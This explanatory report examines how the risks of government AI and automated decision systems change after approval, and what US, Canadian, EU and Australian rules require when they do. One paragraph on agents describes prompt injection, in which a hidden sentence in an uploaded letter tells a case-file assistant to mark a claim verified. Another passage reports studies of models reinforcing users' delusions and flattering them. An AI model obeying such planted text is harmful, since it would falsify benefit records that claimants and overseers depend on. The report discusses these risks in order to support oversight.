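# Keeping oversight of government AI and automated decision systems as their risks change

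## What is being overseen, and by whom?

Governments use software to help decide who receives a benefit, whose tax return is checked further and which travellers may enter the country. Some of these programs follow rules written by officials. Others were trained on past records, and a growing number generate text. Public bodies usually assess a system before they start using it, then rely on the filed assessment afterwards. Oversight means knowing how the system affects people, and being able to change or stop it, for as long as it is in use.

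A benefits office might use three computer programs. A calculator applies a formula from the regulations to a claimant's rent, income and number of children to work out a weekly benefit. A statistical model compares each new claim with thousands of old ones and scores its likelihood of fraud, and investigators start with the highest scores. An AI assistant condenses a sixty-page case file into one page, which a caseworker reads before deciding whether the claimant is eligible.

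The calculator produces an answer that the law has already fixed, provided the programmers copied the law correctly. The fraud model produces a guess about one person based on other people's behaviour, and no statute determines the result. The assistant produces neither an amount nor a score, but it affects what the caseworker knows when deciding. If it leaves out a doctor's letter, the caseworker may decide without knowing the letter exists.

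The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes cost calculations that use published prices and formulas. It includes fraud-probability estimates, as well as summaries that officers use to determine eligibility, even though an officer makes the final decision. The test is whether the software replaces or assists human judgement, whatever technique it uses. A simple set of rules can therefore fall within the directive if people wrote the rules from their own experience and discretion. If programmers had to decide what counts as income for someone with irregular pay, their calculator contains that sort of judgement and applies it to everyone.

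The United States decides which systems count as AI by the technique they use. The current policy, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. Its definition of AI excludes systems whose behaviour comes only from human-defined rules. It includes simple statistical models, as *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) points out. The paper's example is a set of logistic regression models, formulas that turn facts about a patient into a probability, which the Department of Veterans Affairs uses for its patients.

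### Terms

An *automated decision system* is software that uses fixed rules or a learned model to make an administrative decision or supply part of the judgement behind one. An administrative decision is one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. A *generative system* is built on a model that produces text, images or code on request. The categories overlap. For example, the case-file assistant is a generative system, and it becomes part of an automated decision system once its summaries are used in decisions about eligibility.

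*Generative AI in public administration in light of the regulatory awakening* (Weerts, 2025) describes three ways public bodies acquire generative systems. They can build one, as the European Commission's translation department did with its summarising tool eSummary. They can buy one that a supplier adapts to their needs. Or their staff can use a public tool such as ChatGPT. Building a system takes money and expertise but leaves the administration in control. With a purchased tool, control depends largely on the contract, and with a public tool the administration has very little control.

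*Risk profile* means who a system can harm, how, how often, how badly, and how likely it is that someone will notice the harm and correct it. The three programs in the benefits office differ most in how easily their errors can be noticed and corrected. An error in the calculator affects every claimant in the same position, so it can do enormous damage, but anyone can demonstrate it by working through the regulations by hand. The fraud model will be wrong about some people even when it works as designed, and a family under investigation can hardly tell a bad score from a reasonable suspicion. The assistant's mistakes are scattered across files, and finding one requires someone to read the original documents, which is the work the office bought the assistant to avoid.

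An *impact assessment* is a written examination of a system's purpose, data, likely harms and safeguards, usually done before the system is used. An *inventory*, or register, is a list of the AI or automated systems that a public body uses. Governments often publish these lists.

*Substantive oversight* is oversight by people who know what a system now does and can change or stop it. *Formal compliance* is meeting a requirement on paper, whether or not anyone understands or controls the system. For example, for deployed systems in the riskiest category, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists nine risk-management fields on the federal inventory form, seven of them multiple choice. One field records whether a process exists for ongoing monitoring. An agency could truthfully choose "yes" even if nobody had carried out the process for a year. It could give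 the same answer if it had substantive oversight. For the case-file assistant, that might be a supervisor who checks fifty summaries a month against the files, notices that employers' letters have started to go missing, and has the authority to switch the tool off that afternoon.

### The approval sequence

The names and order of the steps vary between governments, but a system usually goes through a proposal, a risk classification, an impact assessment, a sign-off, an inventory entry and then scheduled reviews. Each step relies on certain things staying as they were when it was completed.

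In the proposal, a programme office describes the problem, the tool, the intended users and the data. Everyone who reviews the proposal later examines the purpose stated there, and assumes that staff will keep to it and that the tool will not be extended to another team or another group of claimants.

How much scrutiny a system gets depends on how it is classified. In the US, AI is *high-impact* if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies that use high-impact AI must follow minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a route of appeal. An agency that does not follow them must stop using the system. Friedler and Selbst note that this requirement survived the change from the Biden to the Trump administration. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they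 stay limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

OMB's definition of high-impact AI depends heavily on the phrase "principal basis." OMB wants safeguards in proportion to risk, and a threshold spares agencies a full assessment of every minor tool. But Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Friedler, who worked on the Biden-era policy, told the same outlet that it is much easier to tell whether a system is part of a decision than whether it is the main part. Agencies decided that 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB's policy presumes they are. Those decisions could become wrong if people later rely more on the output. A caseworker who only glances at a summary in January may read nothing else by June, even if the code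 has not changed.

Canada classifies by arithmetic. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If *R* is the risk score and *M* the mitigation score, the final score *S* is:

- *S* = *R*, if *M* is below 80% of its maximum
- *S* = 0.85 × *R*, if *M* is at 80% or above

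The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the project in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75%. A project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, "high impact". If it also has 62 mitigation points, the deduction lowers its score to about 45%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must make the final decision at Level III, but the system may decide alone at Level II. The instructions also tell staff who do not know an answer to select the lowest-scoring option, which lowers the project's score when the question is about risk.

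In a US impact assessment, an agency records the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a plan for reassessment. Canadian departments complete their assessment at the start of design and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system the team built. The findings hold for the model version, data and population that the assessors examined. For the fraud model, relying on those findings next year means assuming that the new claimants will resemble those in the old records.

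In the United States, a reviewer from inside the agency who took no part in development then comments on the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Under the 2023 Canadian text, the approval required depends on the system's level. Levels I and II need no particular approval, Level III needs approval from the department's deputy head, and Level IV needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Whoever signs is relying on the safeguards in place that day, such as trained caseworkers and an appeals office with time to hear appeals, and on a successor to take over responsibility for the risk when the signatory changes jobs.

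US agencies must update their inventories at least once a year, and OMB encourages continuous updates. An inventory entry can still become outdated within the year, and a system's risks can change between scheduled reviews. To address this, both governments also require reassessment after a significant change, which their rules define differently, but that depends on someone noticing the change and recognising it as significant. The Canadian tool suggests more frequent reviews where a system handles high volumes, is rated Level III or IV, or works in a fast-changing environment.

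### The overseers and what they see

The caseworker is closest to the system and sees one output at a time, next to one person's file. She may spot a summary that contradicts a letter, but she can't see the error rate. If the fraud model never flags a certain kind of claim, she won't see that pattern either.

The operating team, the staff who run the system day to day, can see logs, test results and complaints in bulk. How much of the system's inner workings they can inspect depends on who built it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed US uses for which agencies gave development details. Under OMB's memorandum, an agency without access to the code, model or data must test by other means, such as querying the service and observing its responses, or giving the supplier test data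 and obtaining the results.

Every US agency must appoint a chief AI officer, a senior official who sits above the team. This officer keeps the inventory, tracks which uses count as high-impact, and can waive individual safeguards in writing. Large agencies also have a governance board, chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent, with members from legal, privacy, budget and civil rights offices. In Canada, the equivalent duties fall by default to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. These officials can stop a system, but they normally see only assessments, reviewers' comments, waiver requests and status reports.

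Auditors come from outside the agency and can demand records, but they often audit those records rather than the systems they describe. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the requirements for them. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and told 15 to add missing information to their inventories and bring the data into line with the guidance. This work is useful, but it checks only the inventories, and a system whose entry meets every requirement can still treat people badly.

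A court sees a single contested decision and the evidence that the parties bring, months or years after the event. An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against public bodies, may see several similar cases and ask why they look alike. Both depend on someone complaining. Courts also face a legal obstacle in reviewing the case-file assistant in particular. Weerts explains that preparatory and informative measures do not bind people outside the administration, so in principle they escape judicial review. A claimant can challenge the refusal of her benefit, but it is harder for her to challenge the summary that the caseworker read beforehand, which she may not know exists.

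The public sees what governments publish about their AI systems. Sanders and Schneier (2026) complain in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that the US inventory typically describes each use in one sentence, and rarely in more than a paragraph. They point to France, where a 2016 law gives people notice when an algorithm has automated a decision about them and lets them appeal to a human. Canada publishes the results of its impact assessments and, since 2025, a register of AI uses.

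### How much there is to oversee

On 14 April 2026 OMB published the combined federal inventory for 2025, which lists 3,611 uses of AI. News reports disagree about the growth because OMB had issued two totals for 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses at 37 agencies in mid-December 2024, and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports the 105% increase from that total. By late January 2025, after late submissions, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 uses at 41 agencies. The 69% increase from this later total is the better comparison because the count is fuller.

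Even 69% overstates the spread of the technology. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting and that its use of AI had not changed in any major way. Without NASA in either year, growth is about 51%.

The total includes planned uses as well as current ones, and roughly 9% of the entries are retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or in pilot at 1,818, about half of the total. Each entry is a use rather than a piece of software, so one product can appear many times. Government Executive found 102 entries that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs, one of which summarises clinical data.

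Generative AI grew from about 6% of AI uses at 11 federal agencies in 2023 to 25% in 2024. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, GAO (2025) counted 32 generative uses out of 571 in the first year and 282 out of 1,110 in the second. Most of the 2024 generative uses were for internal support work such as drafting and finding information, and well over half were still being considered, bought or built.

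Everyday use of AI is now much wider than the number of inventory entries indicates. Agencies may report twenty common uses collectively, such as writing first drafts, summarizing long reports and writing computer code, unless a particular use is high-impact. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act had given at least 10,000 employees access to at least one major chatbot. The inventory includes no entries from the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. It also leaves out systems that run purely on human-written rules, so it can't be used to count the federal government's benefit calculators.

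## How does a system's risk change after approval?

A system's risk can change after approval because somebody alters the system. A supplier may replace the model, or an office may give an assistant permission to act in other software. Risk can also change while the system stays the same, because different people apply for benefits, parliament amends the law, or claimants learn what the software looks for. Staff may start using the tool for new work, stop reading the original documents, or lose the colleagues who used to check the results. Retesting the software may reveal an alteration to it, but the results will look fine if only the office or its claimants have changed.

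### A worked example

Take the case-file assistant in the benefits office, with invented numbers. In its first year it summarises 10,000 files. In 10% of cases the summary settles the decision, because the caseworker doesn't read the file behind it. Some 3% of summaries contain an error serious enough to produce a wrong decision, and supervisors and appeals correct all but 20% of those errors. The average number of wrong decisions that nobody puts right is then:

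*expected uncorrected errors a year = cases × share in which the output settles the decision × error rate × share of errors not corrected*

| | At launch | Two years on | Two years on, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Output settles the decision | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate | 3% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Errors not corrected | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| **Expected uncorrected errors** | **6** | **540** | **270** |

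After two years, the office has six times as many cases, caseworkers rely on the summary five times as often, and the share of errors that goes uncorrected has tripled. Together, these changes produce 90 times as many uncorrected errors, although the model is exactly as accurate as before. If the office repeated its launch test, it would find the same 3% error rate and could honestly report that the assistant had not deteriorated, because the test doesn't measure caseload, reliance, or how many errors go uncorrected.

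Buying a model with half the error rate would cut the total to 270, still 45 times the figure at launch. To return to the launch figure of six through accuracy alone, the office would need a model that makes a serious error in about one summary in 3,000. If the office kept the old model and caseworkers went back to reading the file in 90% of cases, the total would fall to 108.

Some of the increase comes from greater use of the assistant, which presumably also does more good. But an individual claimant's chance of suffering an uncorrected error also rises 15-fold, from 6 in 10,000 to 90 in 10,000.

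The formula leaves out severity, so a payment that arrives a week late counts the same as an eviction. It also leaves out who bears the errors. If a tenth of claimants submit translated documents and all the errors fall on them, their error rate is 30% while the average is still 3%. Because the formula gives an average, it also hides correlated errors. A faulty update that drops every doctor's letter for a month could harm hundreds of people at once, even in a year when the expected total is small. The four numbers also aren't independent of each other. Caseworkers are probably most tempted to rely on the summary when the file is long and confusing, and those may be the files whose summaries are wrong.

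### The supplier changes the model

Public bodies often use a large language model that the supplier runs, and their software requests it by name over the internet. The supplier can change the safety filters, default settings or hardware behind that name, or substitute a different model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same question twice, and the answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, so some variation is normal even without an update.

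*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence, covering 13 months and 248,400 requests. Each model received a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, and had to decide whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, gender and university varied across 216 profiles, each submitted 25 times per run. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts again.

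The pattern of bias had changed. Facchini tested nine effects together, and a difference that large would arise by chance about five times in a thousand. In 2025 the model gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money than others, and a year later the gap was 0.37. An advantage of 0.30 for French names disappeared. A repeat five weeks later showed much smaller changes in both effects. But none of the nine changes passed the strictest statistical test by itself, so the evidence supports a change in the overall pattern without establishing which bias changed. The 2025 records also lack the supplier's confirmation of which model answered.

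Investing in start-ups isn't government work, but a benefits office has no more control over a hosted model than an investment fund does. Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of six suppliers and hosts. Their stated notice periods for withdrawing a generally available model ranged from none to six months, and none of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice but gave three for a model in the study. From 8 October 2026, Google redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and the old name kept working. Google announced this in its changelog, but an office that reviews its assistant once a year could easily miss it. A public body can avoid the problem by running a downloadable model on its own servers, if it has the staff and machines.

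Some model names, such as those containing "latest", indicate that the supplier may update the model without changing its name. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 and compared the results with tests from August. Another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations with 14 different openings, and GPT-5 graded the replies. In August the model produced about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had roughly reversed.

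A name that refers to one fixed version is safer, but it doesn't prevent every change in behavior. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a Claude model whose supplier promised not to alter it under that name. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs. In the closest configuration the researchers could later recover, it did so in every run. One component of the bias they were measuring had halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The paper concludes that keeping a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) fixed does not keep its behavior fixed.

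Replacing a model, even with a better one, can break a system built around the old one. *AI Assurance* (2026) says a hosted version usually lasts 12 to 18 months after general release, and warns that its successor may interpret the same instructions differently. The small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that output formats could break when a program moved from one Claude model to another. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its results in extra data. A caseworker would ignore the extra data, but a program that reads the claimant's date of birth from a particular place might record nothing.

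### The assistant starts to act

An assistant becomes an *agent* when it can act in other software as well as write text for people to read. An office can make this change gradually. At first, the case-file assistant only reads and summarizes documents. Then the office lets it fill in fields in the case-management system, because caseworkers were already copying that information from its summaries. Next it sends letters asking for missing evidence, and finally it suspends a claim if no reply arrives within 28 days.

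Suppose the assistant overlooks a payslip. When it could only summarise, the payslip was missing from the summary, and a caseworker had a chance to notice. As an agent, it sends the claimant a letter asking for a payslip she has already supplied. She ignores the letter or never receives it, and her payments stop. Any correction now comes after the harm, and she has to ask for it. Errors can also accumulate. If an agent takes ten steps and each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about one case in ten will contain a mistake.

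Permission to act also makes hostile documents more dangerous. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, and it can mistake text in a document for an instruction. Someone could hide a sentence in an uploaded letter telling the assistant to mark the claim as verified. An assistant that can only read might at worst produce a misleading summary, but one that can edit records might carry out the instruction. The model may be unchanged even though the office has altered the system, so a test of its summaries would miss the new risk. Testers would have to run the assistant with its permissions switched on, in a copy of the systems it can change.

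### The people and the law change

*Drift* is the specialist term for a change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour, or the relation between its outputs and the truth. It can happen suddenly, as it did for benefits offices in many countries at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when large numbers of people applied for the first time because they had abruptly lost their income. A fraud model trained on earlier claims may have learned to treat a sudden fall in income as suspicious, although such falls were common in 2020.

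Drift can harm people even if the model remains as good at telling honest claims from dishonest ones. Suppose it flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. If 4% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, it flags 320 fraudulent claims and 480 honest ones, so 40% of the people under investigation have committed fraud. If honest newcomers then bring the share of fraud down to 1%, the model flags 80 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones out of 10,000, and only 14% of the people under investigation have committed fraud. These numbers are invented too, but the arithmetic applies to any screening system when the thing it looks for becomes rarer.

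A change in the law can make a correct program wrong. If parliament raises the amount that claimants may earn before they lose benefit, and the programmers take two months to update the calculator, every affected claimant will get too little in the meantime. The program will still pass its tests, because the programmers based them on the old regulations. A tool that summarises information can also become outdated. If a new law makes caring for a relative relevant to eligibility, an assistant with last year's instructions may leave it out of the summary. The Canadian directive on automated decisions and the US policy on AI both exclude many simple calculators, so an office can't count on the reassessments required under those policies to catch an outdated formula.

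People also adapt to a system once they know, or guess, how it works. If claims with round-number rents get high fraud scores, organised fraudsters will soon report a rent of £613. Honest tenants who pay £600 will still report £600, and they will make up a growing share of the people investigated. The office may not notice, since it mostly investigates the claims that the model flags and learns little about the others. If it retrains the model on those investigations, the next version will miss the same kinds of fraud.

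Adaptation can also move a harm to where nobody is measuring it. Facchini cites a study of ride-hailing platforms that had changed what drivers could see about a passenger before accepting a trip. The discrimination that earlier researchers had found at the request stage was gone, but drivers were now cancelling on some passengers after accepting them. A public body that removes names from files could have a similar problem if caseworkers infer a claimant's origin from another document.

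### Use spreads

Staff can give a general-purpose assistant new tasks without anyone having to write new software. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) drew on 31 interviews across eight administrations in Europe. It found that staff used generative tools for drafting, summarising, coding, learning and analysis, and moved between official and outside tools according to convenience. Some of this use is *shadow AI*, meaning the use of tools that the organisation has not approved or does not know about.

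In the benefits office, the team that handles overpayment disputes might start using the eligibility team's assistant. Dispute files contain handwritten letters and years of bank statements, and a mistake could leave someone with a debt of thousands. The 3% error rate came from ordinary eligibility files, and the rate on dispute files may be much higher. The code would be the same, and the inventory entry would still read "summarises case files".

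The number of users can rise very quickly. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that 80,000 US defence personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million six months later. They use the tools for tasks such as drafting reports that Congress requires, which the Pentagon's chief technology officer says can take five hours instead of 200. The article also describes the same kind of chatbot being used to help make a funding decision, where the consequences are more direct. According to court documents, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up under President Trump, used ChatGPT to flag federal funding for diversity initiatives. It cancelled a museum's $350,000 grant for a new heating and ventilation system.

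### Staff come to rely on the output

A caseworker who has read a hundred accurate summaries has good reason not to check the next one against the file. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that relying on a polished draft is rational for each busy official because approving it takes much less work than reconstructing the record behind it. Niu compares this with imperial China, where the emperor kept the right to decide but the people who selected and drafted his papers gained much of the power. The paper offers a theory about institutions and doesn't measure how much any office relies on AI. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for an individual's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

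Reliance can then pass from one official to the next. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Hopkins draws on more than 17 years in British policing, safeguarding and related work. He argues that once a summary is in the file, later reviewers tend to start from it instead of returning to the source. For example, a claimant might tell her interviewer that she can climb stairs "on a good day". If the summary says only "can climb stairs", the caseworker may refuse her claim, and the official who reconsiders it may repeat the mistake by starting from the same summary, even though the second review was supposed to be independent. Hopkins adds that staff often correct a draft without recording the correction, so managers may think a tool is reliable when careful employees are fixing its output every day.

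Experiments show that summaries alter what they summarise. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two classifications differed in about 22% of cases. In the interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral. About 6% of summaries relied too heavily on the beginning of the text. An assistant with these faults could make a desperate letter sound bland or miss the medical evidence on its last page.

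The models were small or old, including GPT-3.5, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also assumed, based on earlier psychology research, that altered wording changes decisions. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) reviews more direct evidence, including a finding that text from language models shifted people's buying decisions. It also cites Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that AI summaries of scientific studies often left out the limits of a finding and stated its conclusions too broadly. Benefit decisions depend on similar limits, such as whether someone can work full-time or only for a few hours.

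### Fewer people check

The share of a system's output that people review can fall without anyone deciding to review less. A supervisor who checks 50 summaries a month reviews 6% of the total when the office handles 10,000 a year, and 1% when it handles 60,000. Budget cuts, hiring freezes and backlogs that pull reviewers onto casework also reduce the share reviewed.

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, has moved a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, from a pilot into everyday use. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), technical specialists in the pilot checked every summary before a decision-maker used it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions. But the decision-makers used only summaries that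 had passed inspection, so the finding can't show what happens without the specialists' checks.

When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, Norris (2026), the minister, cited the pilot's 9% in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament. The tool went into operation a week later. In a second answer, Norris (2026) said that decision-makers must read all the evidence and that staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions. He did not mention anyone checking each summary before use. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. It also found a higher error rate in the samples than in the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries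 (22%) failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so "failed" may cover more than the faults that specialists looked for in the pilot.

The ministry says that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it regularly monitors the tools. It has also promised updated evaluations (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). If every decision-maker reads the whole transcript carefully, many errors in the summaries will do no harm. But in the pilot, decision-makers who had the tool reported getting through transcripts 32% faster, and some of the time saved may have come from the reading that would catch a mistake.

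The Home Office has also said that the tool does not learn or change as people use it. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that nobody has verified this. Even if the model and its error rate have stayed the same, a faulty summary that a specialist would have removed in 2024 can now reach the person deciding the claim.

### Risks that fall

Risk can also go down after approval. When Kirgis and colleagues compared two versions of ChatGPT through its public website, the older GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once a turn. In Facchini's study, several biases shrank while the model's name stayed the same, including a penalty for founders from British universities.

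Offices can also make errors easier to correct. The Home Office's pilot summaries did not cite the relevant passages in the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Adding those references would let a decision-maker check a doubtful sentence in seconds, even if the model made as many mistakes as before. Staff may learn which documents an assistant handles badly and read those themselves. A new law can also remove a class of errors by replacing a complicated test with a flat payment.

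An outdated assessment can therefore overstate a risk as well as understate it, and an office may keep paying for checks that no longer find anything while claimants wait. But an improvement on one measure isn't enough reason to drop the checks, because another may have worsened. In Facchini's study, the older DeepSeek model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. A year later, its successor had cut the gap in money to about €9,000, but it funded elite founders 33 points more often than others.

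## What do the rules require when a deployed system changes?

Suppose a backlog builds up in the benefits office, and the team starts using the case-file assistant's summaries to sort new claims. Claims that look complete and simple go into a fast queue, which caseworkers clear within days. The others go into a slow queue, where people may wait two months for their money. Nobody has changed the software, and a caseworker still decides every claim. But if a summary leaves out a doctor's letter, the claim may now look incomplete and wait two months in the slow queue before a caseworker opens the file.

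Canada's rules clearly require the office to update its assessment. It is debatable whether US and Australian policies do. The EU's AI Act requires nothing yet because its rules for this kind of system start to apply in December 2027, and it is debatable whether those rules will require an update.

### Which rules apply, and from when

The US policy, issued by OMB in April 2025, applies to AI that agencies already had as well as to new AI. OMB gave agencies a year to document the minimum practices for high-impact systems.

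Canada's directive covers systems in production that departments developed or procured after April 2020. In the 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gave existing systems extra time to meet five requirements, including bias testing and peer review. That text, which the Secretariat amended again in 2025, has no clause that brings in a pre-2020 system when a department later modifies it. Rebuilding such a system might count as developing a new one, but a department that only put it to a new use could argue that it was still outside the directive.

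The EU's AI Act binds both companies and public bodies, and most of it has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules for *high-risk* AI, the Act's category for uses that can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, were due to start the same day. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list covers some AI that controls access to essential public services, as the European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains, including AI that evaluates whether people are eligible for benefits.

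Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The Omnibus also gives older systems more time. If a high-risk system entered use before the high-risk rules start to apply to it, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A system counts as older if the first unit of its type and model reached the EU market before the rules start to apply. A public office could therefore buy an assistant in 2029 and remain exempt until August 2030, provided the supplier first sold that model before December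 2027 and has not significantly changed its design.

In the meantime, European data protection law requires a written assessment before an organisation processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk, and a review at least when the risk changes. A benefits office whose assistant reads medical letters probably has such an assessment, and the slow queue is a good reason to reopen it.

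Australia's Digital Transformation Agency sets technology policy for the federal government. Version 2.0 of its policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect on 15 December 2025, and the policy's duties phase in after that date. They apply to each use of AI rather than to each product. A use is in scope if, for example, it could cause more than insignificant harm or will materially influence administrative decisions.

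### What counts as a change

OMB defines a *significant modification* as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The people misled could include users, overseers and anyone the system affects. The definition expressly includes significant changes of context, scope or intended purpose.

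An official can apply this test by rereading the old assessment and asking whether it would now mislead someone. The benefits office's assessment describes a tool that helps caseworkers read files. A supervisor who relied on it would not know that the summaries now determine how long people wait.

OMB's definition of a significant modification is broader than the clause that relies on it. Under that clause, each impact assessment must include reassessment requirements for significant modifications "to an underlying AI system", so an agency could argue that a change in its staff's habits doesn't count. This argument seems weak, because the definition covers context and purpose. OMB also requires agencies to design their monitoring to detect changes in the context of use and the associated data, as well as in the system itself.

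Canadian departments must review and update their assessment on a schedule, including when the system's functionality or scope changes. The clause isn't limited to "significant" changes, so read literally, it covers even a small extension. The directive doesn't define "scope", but if a department that uses summaries to inform eligibility decisions also starts using them to decide who waits, the system's scope has changed in the ordinary sense of the word.

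Under the AI Act, the *provider* of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment before the system enters use to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page treats a later change as a *substantial modification* if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces an explanatory passage of the Act, says that a system with a new intended purpose should count as a new system and undergo a new conformity assessment.

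The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so it doesn't change when caseworkers start using the assistant to sort claims. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. Sorting a backlog by the summaries already on the screen is quite predictable. A lawyer for the office could therefore argue that its staff are misusing the assistant, and that nobody has modified it.

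Canada's definition covers the new sorting practice most clearly, but it may not cover a new model. Suppose the supplier replaces the model behind the assistant and staff use it as before. OMB's definition covers changes to an application's underlying structure or performance, so a new model counts if it meaningfully alters the impact. In Canada, the assistant would still be summarising the same files for the same people, so a department could reasonably conclude that neither functionality nor scope had changed, and might wait for the next scheduled review. In the EU, whether the new model counts would depend on what the provider had foreseen.

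A change to one system can also alter the risks of another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives an example from a hospital. One program scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of its alarm on the ward afterwards. The supplier recalibrates the scoring program under a plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarms may become less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm program. The same could happen in a benefits office whose fraud model reads the assistant's summaries.

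If the claimants change but the software doesn't, there may be no modification, and the rules then depend on monitoring. US agencies must test and periodically review high-impact AI where feasible, and Canadian departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule. In the EU, the Act requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and reviews experience from the system's use to spot any need for correction. The Omnibus replaced a planned compulsory template for this work with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by September 2027.

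### Who decides, and what they must do

In all four systems, the body that uses or supplies the AI is the first to decide whether a change matters. If it decides that the change does matter, the same body bears the resulting burden.

A US agency must first decide whether the assistant is high-impact. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding requests for critical federal benefits. An official who concludes that a use on OMB's list does not meet the definition must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. The chief AI officer may reopen the question at any time. OMB also says that AI can be part of a listed process without being a principal basis for the outcome, so the office could argue that the assistant is not high-impact.

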